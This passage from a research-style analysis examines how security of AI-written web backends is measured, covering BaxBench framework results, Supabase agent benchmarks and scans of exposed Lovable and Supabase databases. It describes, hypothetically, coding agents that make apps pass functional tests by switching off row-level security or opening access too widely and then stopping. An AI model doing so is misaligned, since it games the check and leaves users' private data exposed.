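Executable tests show only how an application handles the requests they send. The official patch for a flaw in Apache InLong, a data-integration system, passed both tests while a related deletion operation remained unprotected. Liu and colleagues discovered this because several model-written patches had also protected the deletion operation, although this had not been requested. A rate based on the original exploit would have counted the application as fixed.

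### When functional tests select the apps

Researchers have good reason to measure security only among working apps, because an app that refuses every request is safe but useless. BaxBench tests both whether each backend works and whether attacks on it succeed. However, a framework default that causes refusals also changes which apps pass the functional tests.

In an invented example, a model writes 90 working apps in a default-allow framework, and 27 of them are exposed. It also writes 90 apps in a default-deny framework. At first, 60 of those work, and 6 of the 60 are exposed. The model then repairs the other 30, 15 of them correctly and 15 by opening access too widely.

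| Apps | Working | Exposed | Rate among working apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| Default-deny, first version | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Default-deny, after repairs | 90 | 21 | 23% |

A benchmark that tested only the first version would show that the default cut exposure by two thirds, but after the repairs the reduction is less than a quarter. The weighted average gives the same final rate of 23%, since two thirds of the apps have a rate of 10% and one third have a rate of 50%.

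The benefit depends almost entirely on how the model repairs those 30 apps. If it repaired them all correctly, the final rate would be 7%. If it opened access in 21 of them, the rate would be 30%, the same as under default-allow. If it opened access in more than 21, the protective default would be the worse choice. Scans of deployed apps mostly cover apps that have already been repaired, since people seldom publish an app whose pages are empty.

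An agent could make such a repair on Supabase, whose page on empty results suggests turning RLS off to see whether it is the cause. That is a reasonable diagnostic step if someone turns it back on. An agent that stopped as soon as the invoices appeared would pass the functional test but leave the table unprotected.

The repair benchmark shows a case of selection caused by formatting rather than by a default. The patching tool rejected many of the models' patches because of formatting errors. When Liu and colleagues sent the tool's error messages back to the models, the number of patches that applied and compiled rose from 602 to 928. The share of those patches with a wrong or incomplete authorization rule also rose from 24% to 32%. The researchers warn against concluding that the feedback made the repairs worse, because it let through patches that would previously have been excluded before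 the security test. If the rate among the first 602 stayed at 24%, the combined rate of 32% implies a rate of about 46% among the additional 326. On that assumption, the initial rate was lower largely because the formatting check had removed many of the weaker repairs.

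## The same apps in fourteen frameworks

Researchers can test whether a framework makes applications safer by having the same application built in several frameworks and attacking every version in the same way. They did this with human programmers long before models could write a backend.

### Nine teams and one specification

*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) examined nine versions of a small website where members take a personality test, search for each other and exchange contact details if both agree. Nine professional teams had written them for a programming contest, three in Java, three in Perl and three in PHP. Each team had 30 hours and chose its own frameworks. Finifter read all the source code and confirmed each suspected flaw by exploiting it. The researchers also ran an automated attack tool against the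 sites. Together, the two methods found 91 vulnerabilities, at least four in every version.

The researchers graded how much help each framework gave against each kind of flaw. Their four levels also fit the authorization features described in earlier sections:

| Level of support | What the developer has to do | Comparable authorization feature |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Nothing, and they can't disable it without dropping the framework | None covered so far |
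| Opt-out | Nothing, but they can disable it | Spring Security's login requirement |
| Opt-in | Switch it on once for the whole application | Global `IsAuthenticated` in Django REST framework |
| Manual | Call a routine every time | An ownership check in a handler |

Security routines that developers had to call themselves did little good. For 37 of the vulnerabilities, the team's framework included a routine that would have prevented the flaw. In 30 of the 91 cases, the team had used the right routine correctly elsewhere in the same application, so it knew about the protection but forgot or didn't bother to use it. Some of the coding agents in Datadog's test were inconsistent in the same way.

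Automatic support (any level above manual) did better, at least for session management, which is how a site recognizes a logged-in user from one request to the next. All seven versions with automatic support handled sessions safely, and the two without it did not. The researchers also count cross-site request forgery as a success for automatic protection. In that attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site. Only two versions were safe from it, and they were the only two whose frameworks offered any support against it. But one of them had only manual support, so this is weaker evidence for automatic protection than the session result.

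Several teams used frameworks in which secure password storage was opt-in. Four of those teams never turned it on and stored passwords insecurely. A developer could overlook global `IsAuthenticated` in the same way.

The study provides much less evidence about authorization. Five versions had no flaws that let a user bypass authentication or authorization, and the other four had one or two each. Finifter and Wagner knew of no framework that prevented authorization bypass automatically, because doing so requires a correct policy, which the framework can't supply, so they had no protective access default to evaluate. They also caution that nine applications are a small sample and that the teams chose their own languages, so better programmers may have favoured one of them. Three of the 19 statistical tests gave significant results, and chance alone would produce about one.

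### How BaxBench compares frameworks

BaxBench, a February 2025 benchmark of model-written backends, repeats this design on a larger scale and assigns the framework instead of letting the programmer choose. It has 28 scenarios, each describing a small backend such as a calculator, a shop or a newsletter service. It combines each scenario with 14 frameworks in six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The original evaluation covered 11 models, all now superseded.

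For each task, the model receives an OpenAPI description of the routes, usually with a plain-language summary, and the name of the framework to use. The benchmark runs the finished application in an isolated container and checks it with functional tests and exploits that security experts wrote by hand for each scenario. Both send requests through the application's web interface, so the same tests apply to a Django version and a Rails version. Some exploits also inspect the server's files, database or memory use.

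The benchmark produces two main scores:

```
working            = solutions that pass every functional test
                     / all solutions

working and secure = solutions that also withstand every exploit
                     / all solutions
```

A successful exploit is strong evidence of a flaw, but an exploit can also fail on insecure code because it is the wrong attack. To measure how much this matters, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, had language models write a second set of tests for the same 28 scenarios and ran both sets on the same solutions. The new exploits succeeded against more than twice as many solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of solutions that were working and secure fell from 60% under the original tests to 44% under the new ones. One of the researchers inspected all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound. The original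 exploits therefore seem to have missed many real flaws, and BaxBench's published rates of insecure code are probably too low.

The hand-written functional tests were less reliable than one might expect. The old and new test sets agreed on 80.9% of solutions. Von Arx and colleagues examined the largest disagreements and found faulty tests in two of the original scenarios and ambiguous specifications in two others. One of the faulty tests affects the access-control results below.

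### What the three prompts change

BaxBench presents each task with one of three prompts. The first contains no security instructions, the second adds a general reminder to follow good security practice, and the third, the "oracle" prompt, lists the weaknesses that the exploits target. An ordinary user could not write the oracle prompt without knowing the tests, but it helps identify what Farinha calls specification failures, because a model will often avoid those weaknesses once the prompt mentions them.

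On BaxBench's public leaderboard, which Farinha cites, the oracle prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 56% working and secure to 69%. The following results come from Farinha's own run of Opus 4.5, which used only the FastAPI framework, and from the tests by von Arx and colleagues:

| Model | Instructions | Working | Working and secure | Exploited, among working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 93% | 61% | 35% |
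| Opus 4.5 | Oracle | 96% | 82% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | General reminder | 80% | 70% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as an agent | Write your own tests | 81% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | General reminder | 57% | 52% | 9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | Write your own tests | 74% | 59% | 20% |

These figures cover every kind of weakness, including injected database commands and badly stored passwords, so they don't measure how often authorization checks are missing. But they support the specification explanation, because naming the weaknesses more than halved the share of Opus 4.5's working applications that the exploits could break. For Sonnet 4.5, even a general reminder coincided with a ten-point gain, with almost no loss of working applications.

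The results for GPT-5 resemble the previous section's invented example of repaired apps. As an agent that could run and correct its code, GPT-5 produced 17 more working applications per hundred tasks, but only seven more that were both working and secure. If its other working applications were as safe as before, ten of the additional 17 were exploitable. The comparison is imperfect because the agent wrote new solutions instead of repairing the old ones, and because it was told to test its work for correctness and security, while the version without tools got the general reminder. Sonnet 4.5 became less secure as an agent without producing noticeably more working applications, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

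Strict code can also lose points for reasons unrelated to access. When Farinha gave Opus 4.5 the general security requirements described earlier, the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21 out of 28, while the number both working and secure went from 17 to 18. Six applications that had worked without the requirements now failed. Two contained ordinary programming errors, but the other four were stricter than the functional tests allowed:

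- One refused to start with the 11-character secret that BaxBench supplied.
- One rejected a request because it contained an unknown field.
- One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`.
- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

The stricter applications were also harder to attack. Farinha could not complete the security tests on 10 of the 28, up from five, because the applications rejected input that the exploits needed. A framework that validates input strictly by default could lose functional points in the same way, so its remaining solutions would be a different selection from those in a more lenient framework.

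### Access-control rates by framework

Two of the weaknesses that BaxBench tests for concern access control, and both are listed in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-284, improper access control, broadly covers resources that an application fails to restrict properly. CWE-863, incorrect authorization, covers applications that perform an authorization check but get it wrong.

Without security instructions, *BAXBENCH* reports these rates for some of its frameworks:

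| Weakness | Framework | Rate among working solutions |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-284 | Django | 3% |
| CWE-284 | Flask | 7% |
| CWE-284 | Express | 13% |
| CWE-284 | Fastify | 31% |
| CWE-863 | Express | 0% |
| CWE-863 | Rails | 50% |
| CWE-863 | Lumen | 62% |

Flask is a minimal Python framework, Fastify is a JavaScript framework similar to Express, and Lumen is a small PHP framework. Authorization defaults should not be credited for Django's lead over Fastify in this table, or for Express's lead over Rails, though someone choosing a framework for the invoicing app could read each lead as a strong argument for the higher-scoring framework.

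The simplest reason is that all six frameworks leave a new route open to everyone until the developer adds a check or switches on a gate. This shared default can't explain a difference between Django and Fastify. Spring Security, which requires a login by default, isn't among the 14 frameworks.

The Django result also doesn't measure the effect of permission classes, because Django REST framework, which provides them, isn't among the packages listed for BaxBench's Django environment. The listed packages are Django itself, sqlparse (which processes database queries) and PyJWT (which creates and reads login tokens). A model asked for a private route therefore has to write its own check in a plain Django view, much as it would in Flask.

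Some of the CWE-284 cases in BaxBench aren't about authorization in the sense used here. They can coincide with path traversal, in which a requester sends a file name such as `../../secrets.txt` to reach files outside the intended folder. The label fits because the application has given a stranger access to something private, but the cause is careless handling of file names. Requiring a login would limit who could carry out the attack, but an ownership rule on invoices wouldn't prevent it.

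The newer tests give an idea of how much this overlap could matter. Von Arx and colleagues report the number of working solutions for each scenario and the share that passed each security test. In a file-search scenario, 69.0% of 174 solutions passed the path-traversal test, and the same share passed the CWE-284 test. The two rates are also identical in an image-sharing scenario. The percentages work out to 143 solutions that failed a CWE-284 test across six BaxBench scenarios, 55 of them (38%) in these two. Newer models wrote many of these solutions, so the share in the original framework table may differ.

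The categories are also uncertain. When von Arx and three other reviewers (all but one of them co-authors of the study) examined a sample of the new exploits, they judged 97% to be sound overall but only 81% to have the correct CWE label, and they often disagreed about the labels. A reader could take "incorrect authorization" to mean that the model wrote a faulty check, when another reviewer would have given the same flaw a different label.

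The framework table also gives rates without counts. A rate of 50% in Rails could mean one exploited solution out of two, or 50 out of 100. Without the counts, nobody can calculate how much of the difference between frameworks is due to chance.

### Whether the specifications state the access rules

A missing ownership check is a failure to follow instructions only if the specification defines who may read the record. According to Farinha, secure-code benchmarks, including BaxBench, give a functional task without security requirements. The OpenAPI format has fields for login requirements but none for ownership rules.

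In BaxBench's Login scenario, the specification does declare an access rule, but the rule is wrong. The application has one route for registering and another for logging in, and a few lines at the end of the specification require a token on every route. Applied literally, the rule would require new users to have a token before they could create the account they need to get one.

This is the same mistake as switching on a login gate and forgetting to exempt the login page. A sensible programmer would ignore the declaration, but one of the functional tests that von Arx and colleagues generated for this scenario checked that registration was protected. Only three Login solutions passed the new functional tests, compared with 142 in a scenario for creating users, and the mistaken test is probably the main reason. Solutions that correctly left registration open failed that test and were excluded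 before the security rate was calculated.

### Later results by framework

No published table appears to give access-control rates by framework for models released since the original evaluation. Von Arx and colleagues do have a table that lists FastAPI, Fastify and Gin (a Go framework), but it compares three sets of tests, each developed using example solutions in one of those frameworks. The researchers ran all three sets on the same collection of solutions, so the table doesn't show how securely a model writes code in each framework. Sonnet 4.5 scores 44%, 44% and 48%, which indicates that the results depend only slightly on how the researchers built the tests.

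*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports its BaxBench results by programming language rather than by framework. Its method, prompting a model with task-specific risks, gave the largest improvement in Go. Several frameworks use Go, so the contribution of each one can't be separated from this result.

In the closest recent comparison, Farinha had an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 build all 28 scenarios in both FastAPI and Flask. With no security instructions, exploits succeeded against 7 of 23 working FastAPI applications and 6 of 24 working Flask applications. With the oracle prompt, they succeeded against 2 of 22 for FastAPI and 3 of 18 for Flask, so Flask then had the higher rate. These differences are small enough to be chance, since the agent built each application only once. Both frameworks also leave new routes open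 by default, so even a large difference would not have been evidence about defaults.

### How the mix of scenarios moves the rate

The mix of scenarios among each framework's working solutions may also explain why CWE-863 rates range from 0% in Express to 62% in Lumen. In the original results, this weakness appears in four scenarios. Across all frameworks, it affects 68% of working solutions to Unsubscribe and almost none of those to Login, ShopOverview and SecretStorage. A framework's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many of its working solutions are for Unsubscribe.

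The weighted average from the previous section shows how large the effect could be. If the rate in the other three scenarios is treated as zero, the overall rate is 0.68 times Unsubscribe's share of the working solutions. The mixes below are hypothetical:

| Share of working solutions that are Unsubscribe | Overall CWE-863 rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% (equal numbers from all four scenarios) | 17% |
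| 50% | 34% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 91% | 62% |

Changing an equal mix of scenarios to one that is three-quarters Unsubscribe triples the overall rate, although the rate within each scenario stays the same. Differences in the mix alone could produce the published figures for all three frameworks. For that to happen, Express would have no working Unsubscribe solutions, and Unsubscribe would make up about 74% of the solutions in Rails and 91% in Lumen.

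That doesn't prove the mix of scenarios caused the differences, because models may also have written better Unsubscribe code in some frameworks than in others. But the mix must have contributed to Lumen's figure. If the other three scenarios added almost nothing in Lumen either, its apparently poor record on authorization comes mostly from Unsubscribe. Unsubscribe would then have to make up at least 62% of the solutions counted in Lumen, even if every working Unsubscribe solution had the flaw.

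Only working solutions count, so the mix depends on the functional tests. Von Arx and colleagues found a faulty test in two scenarios, including Unsubscribe, where the application should receive an email and take the address off a newsletter if the message contains the word "unsubscribe". BaxBench's test messages had extra blank lines at the beginning and end, which the email format standard doesn't allow. Solutions that followed the standard rejected the messages and failed. Programming languages have different libraries for reading email, and some are probably stricter than others, so the fault could have removed most Unsubscribe solutions in one framework and few in another. If it removed all of them in Express, the 0% rate there doesn't measure how well models handle the one scenario where the weakness is common.

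Unsubscribe is also a poor test of a login default. The request arrives as an email, so there may be no logged-in user. The developer would have to exempt the route from the login check, as with the payment webhook in Django. The application would still have to check whether the email was enough to authorize removing that address.

The counts from von Arx and colleagues make it possible to repeat the calculation with a real mix. Their tests for CWE-863 cover a slightly different group of BaxBench scenarios, including a service called UptimeService but not SecretStorage. The numbers of failures below come from converting their percentages back into whole solutions:

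| Scenario | Working solutions | Failed the CWE-863 test |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 3 | 0 |
| ShopOverview | 63 | 5 (8%) |
| UptimeService | 147 | 95 (65%) |
| Unsubscribe | 173 | 167 (97%) |
| Total | 386 | 267 (69%) |

The overall rate is 69%, but it would be 42% if each scenario had equal weight. The mistaken Login test accounts for much of the gap. If as many Login solutions as Unsubscribe solutions had passed the functional tests, and none of those Login solutions had the flaw, the total would be 267 failures out of 556, or 48%. A single incorrect assumption about whether registration needs a token could therefore have raised the measured rate of incorrect authorization by about 20 percentage points.

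This real mix covers all 14 frameworks together, so it doesn't show the mix within Rails, Lumen or Express. The public dataset for *BAXBENCH* contains the specifications, allowed packages and possible weaknesses for each task, but no model solutions or test results. A researcher with the solutions could compare frameworks within each scenario and weight the scenarios equally. That would remove the effect of the mix, but the Unsubscribe comparison would still include only solutions whose email library accepted the malformed messages.

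## How often Supabase protection is missing or wrong

Many Supabase apps have no handlers for a benchmark like BaxBench to attack, so the evidence about them comes from Supabase's tests of coding agents on its own tasks and from security companies' scans of live apps. Supabase could keep the task fixed and vary what the agent was given to read, but its tests are small and it had an interest in the results. The scans cover thousands of apps but provide little information about how the apps were built.

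In both cases, it matters whether nobody enabled row-level security (RLS) or somebody enabled it with a policy that admits the wrong people, because Supabase can prevent only the first problem by changing a default.

### The agent skill and the open benchmark

Supabase's agent skill is about 100 lines of instructions that a coding agent loads before working on a Supabase project. They include a step to check the current documentation and a list of security requirements, such as never basing authorization on data that users can edit. In an earlier version, the security advice was in separate files that agents sometimes skipped, so Supabase moved it into the main file.

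The April test by Supabase used this skill. Its full results, for four agents on six scenarios per condition, are these:

| Model | Training alone | With Supabase's tools | With tools and skill | Total gain, in scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 58% | 50% | 67% | 0.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 58% | 71% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 71% | 88% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42% | 63% | 71% | 1.75 |

The last column converts the difference between the first and third scores into scenarios, each worth about 17 points. Pass-or-fail grading of six scenarios can't produce scores such as 58%, so the grading model must have given partial credit or Supabase must have averaged several runs. All four agents improved, which is better evidence than any single score. But they were all tested on the same scenarios, so most of the gain could come from one or two where the skill helped a lot.

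Supabase describes only one scenario in detail, which covers views and `security_invoker`. The skill tells agents to use that setting, so the scenario measures whether an agent follows an instruction it has just received. It doesn't measure whether agents enable RLS or write correct policies, because the setting matters only when the underlying table already has both. Supabase says it kept seeing missing RLS but doesn't give a rate.

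On 31 July, Supabase (2026) released an open benchmark with stronger grading. Agents work in a real Supabase environment. Where possible, a program checks the outcome, such as whether a user can access certain data, and a language model grades the rest. Supabase took the scenarios from real problems, such as support tickets and bug reports, and chose the smallest set that covered every product area, topic and stage of work.

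In the app-building stage, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored 100% without the skill, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89%, and Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini each scored 78%. With the skill, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100%, and GPT-5.4 mini reached 89%. These scores would fit a set of nine pass-or-fail scenarios. If so, Sonnet 5 passed two more scenarios with the skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 mini each passed one more.

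These scores are much higher than April's, but better models can't be the whole reason, because the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, also scored higher in July. It scored 63% in April with Supabase's tools and no skill, and 78% in July without the skill. The scenarios and the grading changed between the two tests.

One change is that the July benchmark lets an agent try again after a failure before it receives a grade. Supabase does this to avoid failing agents for bad luck. If both attempts had the same chance of success and were independent, a final score of 78% would mean a first-attempt rate of only 53%:

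```
1 − (1 − 0.53)² ≈ 0.78
```

Agents probably fail the same hard scenarios repeatedly, which would put the first-attempt rate closer to 78%. The first-attempt rate is the relevant one for missing access rules, because the author of an invoicing app that seems to work has no reason to ask for a second attempt.

Supabase's announcement doesn't give a separate score for RLS. One of the benchmark's tasks is to fix a broken policy, but that task already draws the agent's attention to access. A perfect score for building apps is good evidence that the agent can handle ordinary Supabase work, but weaker evidence that it would protect private invoices when nobody has mentioned privacy.

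In the same benchmark, Claude Code consulted the documentation in fewer than 40% of scenarios, even with the skill loaded. It read about two pages per scenario, while Codex with GPT-5.6 read about eight. An agent that relies on its training may not account for a recent change, such as the 2026 removal of automatic grants, until it gets an error.

### Testing the guide to row-level security

Another Supabase post (2026) describes a test of the company's own RLS guide. The guide had almost 57,000 page views in 90 days, and 31% of readers said it was unhelpful. The post is dated 1 August but includes results from after 16 August, so the company must have revised it or published it later.

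The prompt reads like a request from someone with a product idea and no security knowledge. This person wants a to-do app, where people keep their own lists and can share them, and a weather dashboard that anyone can view. The agent has to work out that each list is private unless shared, and that visitors may read the weather data but not change it. The invoicing app needs a similar mix of rules.

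Supabase says its prompt used no leading language and didn't mention RLS, security or policies. However, the prompt asks for "database access rules" and tells the agent to read and follow the RLS guide. The test can therefore show how well the guide works once an agent has it, but not how often an agent would enable RLS without being told to. The grading checklist was more independent of the guide. Supabase built it from expert advice, internal training, outside sources and other documentation so that an agent couldn't pass just by copying the guide.

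The first runs failed a check that visitors have no permission to write to any table. The `anon` role could still insert, update, delete and truncate (empty a whole table) on all six tables, 24 unwanted grants in total. The agents had probably left Supabase's old automatic grants in place instead of writing new ones, since the grader listed the permissions as "still granted" and the remedy was to tell agents to revoke the default grants. Supabase's post, however, describes the agents as granting visitors write access to everything.

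Those grants alone wouldn't have let a stranger delete somebody's to-do list either. With RLS on and no policy allowing visitors to write, Postgres would still have blocked inserts, updates and deletions. RLS doesn't cover truncation, but the Data API has no operation for it. The failed check showed that a second layer of protection was missing, and the post includes no score for the policies themselves.

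Supabase then added steps to the guide for revoking the grants, with code to copy. The check failed through 16 August and passed every day afterwards, which is fairly strong evidence that the change worked. The post doesn't name the agent, give the number of runs, or compare the results with those of an agent that had no guide. A project with the new explicit grants wouldn't have had the 24 permissions unless somebody added them, so it would probably have passed this check even with the old guide.

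Agents also failed to write tests of their access rules. Supabase added testing advice to the guide, but the agents still failed, apparently because they read only the parts that seemed relevant. They succeeded after Supabase moved the test examples next to the policy setup code that a reader would copy. The separate files in the agent skill had caused the same problem. Unlike a default, written advice helps only if the agent reads it.

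### The Lovable scan of 2025

The available figures on how many apps expose data come from scans. The best-known scan concerns Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds working web apps from plain-language descriptions. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, traces the scan to 20 March 2025, when Matt Palmer, an employee of the competing company Replit, looked at Linkable, a Lovable app that turned LinkedIn pages into websites. Palmer could read the email addresses of about 500 users because the app's Supabase database was misconfigured. He alerted Lovable's chief executive on X and, by Palmer's account, Lovable replied that there was no issue.

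The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, scanned 1,645 apps that Lovable featured on its site. In 170 of them (10.3%), anyone could read information about the users. The exposed data included names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys that an attacker could use to run up charges for AI services.

Replit had a commercial reason to publicize a rival's faults, but later scans by companies that don't compete with Lovable found the same kind of exposure. The choice of apps is a bigger problem. They were featured apps rather than a random sample, so the error could exceed the roughly 1.5 percentage points either way that chance would produce in a random sample of this size. Featured apps may be more polished than most, and also more likely to have users and a database. The 1,645 apps could also include some with nothing private to protect, and leaving those out would raise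 the rate.

The finding was listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. According to the record in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an insufficient RLS policy in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 let strangers read or write database tables of the sites it generated. The record gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. "Insufficient" could mean that RLS was off or that a policy was too permissive, so the record can't be used to work out how many of the 170 apps had each problem. Apps already published could also remain exposed after the April date, because an improvement to Lovable's generator would protect only apps made afterwards, and somebody would still have to repair the older databases.

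### What UpGuard and Crissy Field counted

UpGuard's scan of September 2026 was much larger and wasn't limited to Lovable. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* reports that UpGuard collected about 300,000 domains linked to Supabase and tried to read a table called `users` on each one. It found the domains through BuiltWith, a service that identifies the technology behind websites, and through JavaScript files from sites in Google's Chrome UX Report. UpGuard could read tables in 16,326 databases, of which 9,104 contained personal data, according to Abbi Labs.

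Dividing 16,326 by 300,000 gives 5.4%, but that mixes databases with domains, and several domains can share one database. Some domains may also have shown signs of Supabase without storing anything there. The count would be too low if the scan missed apps with an open `invoices` table and no `users` table, but some of the readable tables may have been public on purpose.

Clubic reports that some of the developers had enabled RLS but written bad rules, so their databases were still exposed. It doesn't say how many databases were in that group.

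UpGuard also observed better practice among European developers, which it credits to data-protection law, and more leaks in developing countries. If the pattern is real, Supabase's defaults can't explain it, because they don't vary by country. The difference would have to come from legal duties, professional review or the kinds of app people build.

In November 2026 the German security firm Crissy Field scanned Lovable projects that it had found in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites, in more than 10,500 tables. The same 7,403 sites produce three different percentages:

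| Denominator | Number | Sites with readable email addresses |
|---|---|---|
| All Lovable projects scanned | 159,041 | 4.7% |
| Projects that used Supabase | 34,545 | 21% |
| Supabase projects that returned records without a login | 24,664 | 30% |

The scan found no Supabase database in a large majority of the projects counted in the 4.7% figure, and many of those projects probably had no private data, so the figure is a poor measure of how well people configure Supabase. The 30% figure is also a poor measure, because it leaves out nearly 10,000 Supabase projects that returned no records to a stranger, including any that were properly protected. The 21% figure is the most useful of the three for estimating how often a Lovable app on Supabase shows strangers an email address.

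However, none of the three figures is a confirmed leak rate, because some of these data are meant to be public. A restaurant may store its website's contact address in an open table, and a professional association may publish a member directory. The 71% of Supabase projects that returned some records may also include correctly protected ones. The invoicing app, for example, would return records even with perfect policies, because anyone is allowed to read its price table.

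A count based on email addresses also misses apps that expose other data. Crissy Field found contracts, invoices, photo albums and more than 1,000 passport records, and one forum exposed over 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles. Nobody would have made this data public deliberately. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) puts the number of leaking apps in the same scan at about 4,000, which would be 12% of the Supabase projects. That figure may be based on a narrower definition of a leak than a readable email address.

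Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports an earlier count by the security firm Red Access, which found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. A broad denominator can matter a lot to such a percentage, and this one included everything that was publicly accessible, most of which may well have been harmless. The scan also didn't look at Supabase in particular.

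It would be wrong to read these scans as a trend:

| Scan | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | Apps featured by Lovable | Apps exposing information about users | 170 of 1,645 (10.3%) |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | Domains linked to Supabase | Databases with readable tables | 16,326, from about 300,000 domains |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | Archived Lovable projects on Supabase | Sites with readable email addresses | 7,403 of 34,545 (21%) |

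The 10.3% figure is not directly comparable with Crissy Field's 4.7% or with the 21% figure, because the samples and definitions of exposure differ. Comparing it with 4.7% would suggest that Lovable apps had become twice as safe, while comparing it with 21% would suggest that they had become twice as dangerous. If only about a fifth of the 2025 apps had used Supabase, as in Crissy Field's sample, nearly half of those would have been exposed. That estimate is also unreliable, because featured apps may have used databases more often.

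### Moltbook

In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that the Supabase database of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, was open. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes read and write access to all the platform's data, including 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million API tokens. Wiz reported the fault immediately, and Moltbook secured the database within hours.

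Salmon (2026), in *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys*, traces the flaw to a Supabase key in the site's JavaScript. Browser apps on Supabase normally include a public key, but this one gave strangers so much power because Moltbook hadn't enabled protections in the database. Hiding the key would therefore have been the wrong fix.

The authentication tokens made this worse than an ordinary leak of contact details. They identify agents to the service, so anyone who copied one could presumably act as that agent. The equivalent in the invoicing app would be an open table of login tokens. Bob could take Alice's token from it and read invoice 17, even if the invoices table had a correct ownership policy, because Postgres would treat his requests as Alice's.

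Moltbook also shows why scans that only read data can understate the harm. Crissy Field sent read-only requests, as a responsible scanner should, so its figures don't show how many of those databases let strangers change or delete records. In a scan like UpGuard's, Moltbook would count as one database among thousands. The number of leaked records is also an unclear measure of scale, because Wiz counted only 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million tokens.

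Other apps have had checks that were present but wrong. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes an app for writing exam questions and managing grades, which had more than 100,000 views on Lovable's Discover page. Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found 16 flaws in it. One was a faulty authentication function that blocked legitimate users and let unauthenticated visitors through, so strangers could change grades and delete accounts. RLS was also missing. The reduction hypothesis assumes that someone notices when legitimate users can't get in and then corrects the rule, but according to Rankiteo, this fault was still there when Khan looked.

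### Why the scans can't settle the effect of a default

The Lovable scans started from apps that an AI product had generated, but UpGuard's scan didn't. Clubic quotes UpGuard's researchers as saying that what the sites had in common was that AI coding agents had created them without humans being aware of their configuration. But Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that the researchers also stressed that the scan doesn't establish that AI made all of the affected systems. The statement in Clubic is best read as UpGuard's explanation of the general pattern, not as something it checked for each database.

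Even a large majority of AI-made apps among the exposed ones wouldn't show that AI makes exposure more likely. Let *s* be the AI-made share of exposed databases and *a* the AI-made share of all databases in the scan. Then:

```
exposure rate of AI-made databases       s / (1 − s)
------------------------------------  =  -----------
exposure rate of the others              a / (1 − a)
```

UpGuard's totals don't show what share of the scanned databases, or of the exposed ones, were made by AI, so they can't show whether AI-made databases are exposed more often. Clubic reports that AI makes over 60% of new Supabase databases. If AI also made 60% of the scanned databases, its databases would be exposed as often as the rest if they made up 60% of the exposed ones, and six times as often if they made up 90%. The AI-made share of all scanned databases is probably below 60%, since many are older.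 If it were 30% and AI had made 60% of the exposed databases, AI-made databases would be exposed three and a half times as often as the rest.

The scanners also sent their requests as anonymous visitors, so they couldn't detect an app that requires a login but then lets every customer read the other customers' records. To test for that flaw, a researcher would have to create an account on a stranger's app and request other people's data. Crissy Field used only the access that a site offers to every visitor, which is a sensible ethical limit.

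Querying an open table doesn't reveal which default applied when it was created. An agent may have created one `users` table by running SQL under the old automatic grants. Another may have been created in the dashboard, which turned RLS on, before its owner added a policy that allows everyone access. A stranger sees the same rows in both cases. Only Supabase and the project's owner have the history that would show whether the default failed to protect the table or somebody overrode it.

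The scans also don't include the same apps built on another stack. Without Supabase, the people who described these apps to Lovable might have got an Express server that didn't require a login, which could have been just as open, or they might never have published anything. The exposed Supabase databases are a real problem for the people whose data are in them, but counting them can't show that a different database would have left fewer apps exposed.

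### Projects created after the May 2026 change

In projects created since Supabase stopped granting access automatically, anonymous requests like the scanners' should fail unless an agent or developer has granted access. Comparing projects from before and after the change would be the best available test of displacement in real apps, but the totals from UpGuard and Crissy Field don't separate the two groups.

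The researchers' method of finding sites probably favours older projects too. An app enters the Chrome UX Report only after it attracts visitors, and the Common Crawl archive only after the crawler reaches it. Cybernews reports that Lovable had delivered more than 50 million projects and was adding 1.2 million a week. If that pace had held since 30 May, about 29 million would have come after the change, more than half the total. The actual number is probably lower because Lovable was growing, and many projects have no database. Even so, new projects could make up a large share of all projects but only a small share of those the scanners reached.

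A good comparison would use projects created with the same tool shortly before and after the change. Supabase introduced the change over several weeks, so the researcher would need to know which default each project had. For every table with private data, the researcher should also record whether `anon` and `authenticated` each have a grant, whether RLS is on, and what the policies allow. If grants to `anon` became rarer while always-true policies for `authenticated` became more common, that would be displacement. Supabase could count the grants, RLS settings and always-true policies from information it already holds, without reading any customer's records, but someone would still have to judge which tables were supposed to be private.

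### Who is responsible

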